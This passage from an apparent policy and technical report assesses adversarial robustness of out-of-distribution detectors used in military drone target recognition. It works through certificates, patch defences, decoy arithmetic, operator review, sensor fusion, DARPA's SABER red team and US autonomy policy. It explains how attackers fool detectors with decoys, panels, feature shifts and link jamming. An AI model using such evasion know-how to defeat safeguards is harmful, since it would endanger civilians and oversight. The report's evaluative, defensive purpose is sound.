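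Under an actual attack, DISTRO's AUROC was 83.2%, compared with 64.2% for ProoD. When Franco and colleagues retrained both systems with the same type of classifier, the difference was smaller, at 71.7% compared with 64.6%. They note that the random noise in the diffusion step makes standard attacks much less effective, so a better attack might close part of the gap, and the proof covers only the 59.5%.

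They also report a second guaranteed AUROC, based on smoothing, of 89.0% for DISTRO and 97.2% for ATOM. These figures don't describe a worst case. The theorem behind them applies only when the smoothed confidence p is above one half, and then limits the confidence to

p + 0.80 · Φ⁻¹(p)

for changes smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). If p is 0.6 and σ is 0.12, as in their tests, the limit is 0.80 for changes up to 0.03. Changing every pixel value by a single brightness step already gives a change of 0.22. If p is 0.7, the limit is 1.12, which says nothing, since confidence can't exceed 1.

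When p is one half or less, Franco and colleagues have no limit on the image's score and set it to 0. For a novel image, that is the best possible result for the detector. A cautious evaluation would instead assume that an image without a proof could reach the highest score. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of guaranteed AUROC are not comparable, partly because the smoothing version accepts a certificate no matter how small a change it covers.

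The proof shows that changing an image can raise its smoothed confidence by at most 0.80 times the size of the change divided by σ, even when the confidence is low. With σ at 0.12, a change of 0.03 could therefore raise a tractor's smoothed confidence from 0.20 to at most 0.40. A better calculation would set one maximum change size for every novel image and use this limit to obtain a real guaranteed AUROC, although at this σ the AUROC would be meaningful only for very small changes.

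Published certificates can be checked against attack results, because a guaranteed AUROC can't be higher than the AUROC under an attack that the guarantee covers. In their retrained comparison, ATOM has a guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% for per-pixel changes but 62.8% under attack with the same budget, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. ProoD's average guaranteed FPR95 in the same comparison is 91.9%, a little better than Meinke and colleagues found, but the inconsistency in ATOM's results means that this figure needs confirmation too.

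### Patches of limited size

A printed panel can change a few pixels completely and leave the rest unchanged. Neither a per-pixel budget nor a Euclidean one describes this well. Certified patch defences instead assume a maximum patch size and allow any pattern inside the patch.

One way to do this is to classify many small pieces of the image separately and take a majority vote. Suppose a detector cuts an image 32 pixels wide into 32 overlapping vertical strips, each 4 pixels wide, with the last ones wrapping around to the left edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 strips, wherever it is. If 25 strips are classified as "novel" and 7 as "familiar", the patch can at worst change the result to 17 against 15, and the detector still rejects the image. With 24 votes for "novel", the patch could force a tie.

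The proof holds for any printed pattern, including one optimised with full knowledge of the network. But the detector has to recognise the unaltered tractor as novel from at least 25 narrow strips, and a strip that shows only a wheel or a piece of metal could belong to a tractor or a launcher. The patch must also be no larger than the proof assumes. The certificate doesn't cover a decoy, because a decoy is a different object rather than a tractor with a patch.

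### Recent guarantees at larger scale

Some newer methods work with large networks because they prove properties of the distances between features. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, SPADE, on networks up to the scale of ImageNet. SPADE measures how far an input's features are from those of training images in each class, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small measurements, to decide when a distance is abnormally large.

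Their theorem concerns a training image that an attacker has altered so that it gets the label of another class. With high probability, either SPADE refuses to label the image or the change was at least

(D − r) / M

in size. Here D is a distance that images of the two classes nearly always exceed, r is the largest normal distance between an image and its neighbours in the same class, and M limits how much faster the features can change than the pixels. For example, if D is 0.9, r is 0.3 and M is 20, SPADE will probably catch any change smaller than 0.03.

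The guarantee depends on M, which can be very large for a deep network, and on D being larger than r. Atienza and colleagues ask whether D exceeds r at useful levels of certainty. Their tests used a single-step attack, which is much weaker than PGD. More importantly, the theorem starts from a training image, such as a tank that an attacker wants to pass off as a launcher. It doesn't cover an altered tractor, whose features may have been close to a launcher's before it was altered.

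A detector can also fail while its certificate holds. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes WARDEN, a detector that updates itself as it receives new inputs, with proven limits on how often it rejects familiar inputs and how many of them contaminate its updates. The test moved the features of each novel input part of the way towards those of its nearest familiar neighbour. WARDEN detected 61.5% of novel inputs without this change, 4.1% when the features had moved half of the way, and 0.4% when they had moved three quarters of the way.

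The proven limits held throughout, and WARDEN rejected slightly fewer familiar inputs than before. The attack altered the features directly, which is easier than finding an image or an object that produces them. Features moved that far are also almost copies of familiar ones. But the proofs never guaranteed that WARDEN would detect novel inputs, though an operator who knew only that the detector was certified could easily have assumed they did.

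## What assurance is left for a target recognition system facing an adversary?

A test authority can accept a claim about how often a detector fails with one sensor, on stated objects, against an opponent with specified capabilities. The attack and defence results don't justify accepting a claim that a detector resists deception in general. Narrow claims can justify using a detector to save missiles or reviewers' time, but not relying on it as the main protection for civilians, such as a farmer on a tractor.

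### What a claim has to state

Suppose a developer reports that a detector for a drone camera "is robust to adversarial attack". Nobody can test this claim, because it leaves open what the attacker knows and is allowed to change. A testable version would cover at least six points.

| What to state | Invented example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The opponent has captured a drone and can run its software | Attacks prepared on a substitute model usually work less well |
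| Permitted change | One printed panel on the roof, up to 2 by 2 metres | The result doesn't cover repainting or a wooden replica |
| Sensor | A colour camera in daylight, 60 metres above the ground | Height and light affect how much of a pattern survives |
| Threshold | The developer set it beforehand to accept 95% of unaltered launchers | A stricter threshold stops more decoys but loses more launchers |
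| Tested objects | 300 different civilian vehicles, each with its own panel | Vehicles that resemble launchers are harder to reject |
| Response to rejection | The drone holds fire and a reviewer sees the image within a minute | It determines whether an inlier attack causes a delay or a lost target |

Suppose the testers got 12 of the 300 vehicles accepted as launchers. The authority can treat this 4% as a rough minimum for an opponent's success rate with similar vehicles, because an opponent with the same access could do as well as the testers, and might do better with more time or a better method.

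A test in which every attack fails is harder to interpret. If testers attack a random sample of 30 vehicles without success, the true success rate of their method could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 1% would take 299 failures in a row. Testers have to count vehicles rather than video frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A thousand frames of three vehicles amount to roughly three trials, and three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. All these limits apply only to the testers' own method, and a better attack could succeed more often.

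A certificate supports a stronger claim, but current certificates mostly cover changes to pixel values in an image file. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ProoD's certificate guaranteed the rejection of almost no unfamiliar ones. An authority could accept such a proof as evidence about digital tampering, but it would need separate evidence about physical deception with panels, paint and replicas.

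### 100 launchers and 900 decoys

Suppose an area contains 100 real launchers and 900 decoys, and the classifier labels all of them as launchers. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of the real ones. Without an attack, it also accepts 40% of the decoys.

| Situation | Launchers accepted | Decoys accepted | Real launchers among accepted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
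| Detector, no attack | 95 | 360 | 20.9% |
| Detector, every decoy gets past it | 95 | 900 | 9.5% |

A commander who fires one missile at each of 100 randomly chosen accepted objects would aim at about 21 launchers if there is no attack and 9 or 10 if the attack succeeds. If it succeeds, the system would do slightly better without the detector, because the detector discards five launchers and no decoys.

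A good AUROC doesn't rule this out. In the earlier example with five tractors, the detector accepted two of them and had an AUROC of 95%. After an attack pushed all five just past the threshold, the AUROC was still 90%. Here, the same kind of attack would add 540 decoys to the list of targets.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common decoys are. In an area with 900 launchers and 100 decoys, the same detector would accept 855 launchers and 40 decoys without an attack, so about 96% of the accepted objects would be real. The opponent decides how many decoys to build, so it has a lot of control over how useful the detector is.

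Averaging over several kinds of decoy can also hide a weakness. If a detector has an AUROC of 99% on seven kinds and 60% on an eighth, its average is 94%, but an opponent who discovers the weakness will build decoys of the eighth kind.

### Where small-image benchmarks stop helping

Many of the figures for attacks on OOD detectors come from CIFAR images, but they are fairly good evidence that detectors for military sensors share a weakness. If a detector computes its score from a network's outputs or features, a white-box attacker can usually find a gradient to follow, whatever the image shows. A developer who believes a radar detector is an exception needs to show this by testing it against an adaptive attack.

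The percentages are a poor guide, because they depend on the number of pixels and on the attacker's ability to set each one. The novel images in the benchmarks also tend to differ from the familiar ones much more than one armoured vehicle differs from another.

A pixel budget can also mean something quite different on a radar image, which often shows echo strength in decibels, a logarithmic scale. If the range from 0 to 255 covers 50 decibels, an increase of 8 steps is about 1.6 decibels, which raises the echo's power by more than 40%. A budget of 8/255 would let an attacker do this to every patch of ground in the image. Someone with four metal reflectors can't do that, but can brighten a few pixels by far more than 8 steps.

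Most benchmarks also score single images, while a drone may watch an object for several seconds. If a pattern fools the detector in half of all frames, and the frames are independent, a system that requires 8 acceptances in 10 frames would accept the object about 5% of the time, and one that requires a single acceptance would do so 99.9% of the time. Real frames resemble each other, so the two figures would be closer together. A test on single images can't measure how well either system would work.

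### Sending doubtful images to an operator

Many proposed systems refer rejected images to an operator, who can catch the detector's mistakes. This protects only against errors that cause a rejection. In the example with 900 decoys, the detector normally rejects 5 launchers and 540 decoys, so the operator receives 545 alerts. If the attack gets every decoy accepted, the operator receives only the 5 alerts about real launchers and might take the short queue as a sign that the system is working well.

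Someone monitoring the alert rate could notice the drop, since it is suspicious for a detector to reject almost nothing in an area full of unfamiliar vehicles. The opponent could respond by altering only some of the decoys, or by gradually increasing the number altered, so that the change looks like ordinary variation.

Inlier attacks have the opposite effect. Suppose the opponent leaves the decoys alone but disguises the launchers so that the detector rejects 80 of the 100. The operator now has 620 alerts. At 30 seconds each, one person can review 120 in an hour. If the alerts arrive in random order, those 120 will include about 15 of the 80 rejected launchers, and the other 65 will remain in the queue. The opponent can lengthen the queue further by leaving strange objects around, which requires no knowledge of the network.

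The operator could also review everything the detector accepts. Reviewing the 995 objects accepted in the attacked case would take more than eight hours. Review could work well against a computed pattern in an ordinary photograph, but less well against a good replica or with radar images.

The attack studies described so far tested only software, so they didn't measure how often an operator approves a decoy that the system labels "launcher" with 99% confidence. A trial could show operators the same images with a correct label, a wrong label or no label, at several alert rates, and count how many decoys they approve. Until a developer has run such a trial, the assurance that a person checks every strike gives the authority no estimate of how many decoys would get through.

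Human review also depends on a working radio link. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones in June 2025. Operators chose the final groups of targets on screen, but a drone that lost its signal could still identify and prioritise targets with its onboard software. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can reportedly select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. If a weapon is allowed to keep operating without its link, an opponent can prevent human review by jamming the link, which leaves the detector as the last check.

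### Sensors, secrecy and other safeguards

An independent sensor is probably the most promising safeguard against a printed pattern, since a pattern made for a camera does little to a radar echo. Suppose a camera and a radar each have a detector that accepts 95% of launchers and 40% of decoys, and that their mistakes are independent. If the system accepts an object only when both detectors do, it accepts about 90% of launchers and 16% of decoys.

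| Situation | Launchers accepted | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone, no attack | 95 | 360 |
| Both sensors, no attack | 90 | 144 |
| Both sensors, every decoy fools the camera | 90 | 360 |
| Both sensors, every decoy fools both | 90 | 900 |

If an opponent completely defeats the camera, a two-sensor system still performs as well as the other sensor would alone, without an attack. But this assumes the sensors are independent, which is a strong assumption, since a full-size metal replica may look right to both. Requiring the sensors to agree also makes inlier attacks easier, because a disguise protects the launcher if it makes either detector reject it.

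SABER, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is setting up a red team to attack military AI systems as an opponent would. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says the team has to consider effects on several sensors. This was in answer to a question about a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. Such a test could show whether mistakes on different sensors are independent.

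Secrecy makes computed attacks harder, as the transfer tests on CLIP showed. This protection may disappear once an opponent recovers a crashed drone with its software intact, and it doesn't help against a decoy such as a wooden launcher. DARPA will give SABER's testers different amounts of information about the system to measure how much that access matters. An authority could then require acceptable results with full access and treat secrecy as extra protection.

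Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking a developer's claims. Human Rights Watch (2023) urges the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent. Publishing the form of a claim and the overall result would reveal much less than publishing the model or the patterns that fooled it, although even an error rate may help an opponent decide whether to build decoys.

With regular updates, developers can train the system on tricks an adversary has already used, as with photographs of bombers covered in tyres. But updates also make old test results less reliable, because retraining changes the scores and may require a new threshold. An attack on the old version may still work on the new one. If developers update a model with images from the battlefield, an undetected decoy could enter the training data as an example of a real launcher.

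Red-team tests are the best way to find failures before an opponent does, and one successful attack disproves a claim of complete protection. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told DARPA that no well-developed way exists to check AI systems already on the battlefield for vulnerabilities. A red team also has limited time and imagination, and the opponent may try something the team ruled out as unrealistic.

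Commanders can reduce the harm by limiting where and when a system operates. In an area with 100 launchers and only 100 decoys, 70% of the accepted objects are real without an attack, and 49% are real even if an attack gets every decoy accepted. Choosing an area without civilian traffic would protect bystanders whether or not the detector works. But the opponent can move decoys into the area, and civilians may enter it after planning has finished.

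Moving targets also make such limits hard to apply. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks detected by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether US policy would let the drones search the area for individual tanks from that formation. If it does, the drones have to distinguish those tanks from other vehicles in the area, and could mistake a decoy or tractor for one of them.

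### What governments require and fund

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, has recognised the problem of decoys for more than a decade. The original 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure. It defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. A strike on an altered tractor would fit that definition.

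The current public version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It also covers semi-autonomous functions, including those on armed platforms that people operate remotely, so a weapon with a human operator can still fall under it. Its guidelines are meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. A developer can therefore follow it without learning which attacks to try or what rate of accepted decoys would be too high.

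In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. As of early December, no revised version appears to be public. The memorandum also calls for standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, and for a plan that includes an AI test range if funding is available. Officials will review the test methods before publication, and some may be classified.

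Much will depend on how those methods apply the memorandum's definition of robustness, the ability to maintain "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A detector could meet this definition by performing well on average across weather, distance and vehicle type, but an opponent would look for the one circumstance where it fails. The memorandum mentions adversarial attacks, but in its definition of incident response, which concerns detecting and repairing problems.

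A draft defence bill comes closer to the kind of test that decoys require. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June, would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work as expected "against adaptive adversaries". It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses.

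Those records would be especially useful against outlier attacks, which produce no alert. Investigators could compare the objects the detector accepted with what the weapon hit. They might still miss many cases, because they may be unable to inspect wreckage behind enemy lines.

It is less clear who would do the testing. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the office's oversight list in February 2026 already included only 15 of about 110 fast-track weapons efforts.

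Another GAO report, from October 2026, concerns the Pentagon's own rules for responsible AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials said projects did not always follow the guidelines closely. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and counter-camouflage. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished in April, and that the division responsible had filled only 3 of its 10 posts. GAO also found that the Pentagon counted completed tasks without measuring how well it was putting responsible AI into practice. An office could therefore complete every task and still not know how many decoys its systems accept.

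DARPA's earlier GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) funded work on defences and open tools for evaluating them. SABER focuses on complete systems in the field. According to DARPA, researchers have usually tested attacks under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the security risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The lack of operational demonstrations is a reason to treat alarming laboratory results with caution, but it gives a test authority no evidence that a fielded system is safe.

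Just Security reports that a UN group of governmental experts has met regularly since 2016, and that the UN's New Agenda for Peace sought a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. The main goals remain unmet, partly because governments still disagree about how to define such weapons. A common standard for testing them against decoys seems even further away.

### Whether to rely on these detectors in weapons

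The case against relying on such detectors for lethal decisions is that no one can put an upper limit on how often they will fail. Engineers can measure how often a fuse fails and add a safety margin, but a red team's success rate against a detector is only a minimum for what an opponent could achieve, and the opponent chooses when the failures happen. A pattern that fools one detector may also fool every copy of the same software, so hundreds of drones could make the same mistake on the same day. The victims may include people with no part in the deception, such as a farmer whose tractor someone else has altered.

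Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic go further, on broader grounds than adversarial inputs, and call for national laws and a new treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and organisations are asking for regulation or a ban because of ethical concerns. A government could accept the technical argument without supporting a ban, and instead forbid weapons to fire solely because a detector has accepted the input.

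Supporters of bounded use can reply that the alternatives fail too. Wooden decoy launchers have drawn real cruise missiles, and people may have chosen those targets. A tired operator may also do worse than software. The White House argues that competitors are already using autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight, so refusing to use them could be a military disadvantage. This argument supports having such weapons, but it doesn't show that an OOD detector makes them safe enough.

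The argument is stronger when it concerns a particular use. Just Security describes two drones. Anduril's Altius could carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to attack. The Israeli Harpy could already find and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. Looking for radar signals is a much narrower task than telling a launcher from a tractor, so the authority has fewer kinds of object to test, though Harpy can still attack the wrong transmitter.

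The disagreement depends partly on how much harm a false acceptance would do. If a detector is meant to avoid wasting missiles on decoys in an empty area, an authority can compare the price of the missiles with the results of a red-team test and accept some risk. Those results are not enough when the detector is meant to prevent civilian deaths, because they give only a minimum estimate of the failure rate.

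The risk also depends on what the commander does differently because of the detector. A detector used as an additional filter can only remove objects from the target list. Even if an attack defeats it completely, it adds no tractor that the classifier had not already labelled a launcher, although it may discard a few real launchers. The danger is greater if good test results lead the commander to drop the operator's review or send the drones into an area with more civilian traffic. To justify either change, an authority would need an upper limit on how often an opponent can succeed with the objects and materials available in the field.
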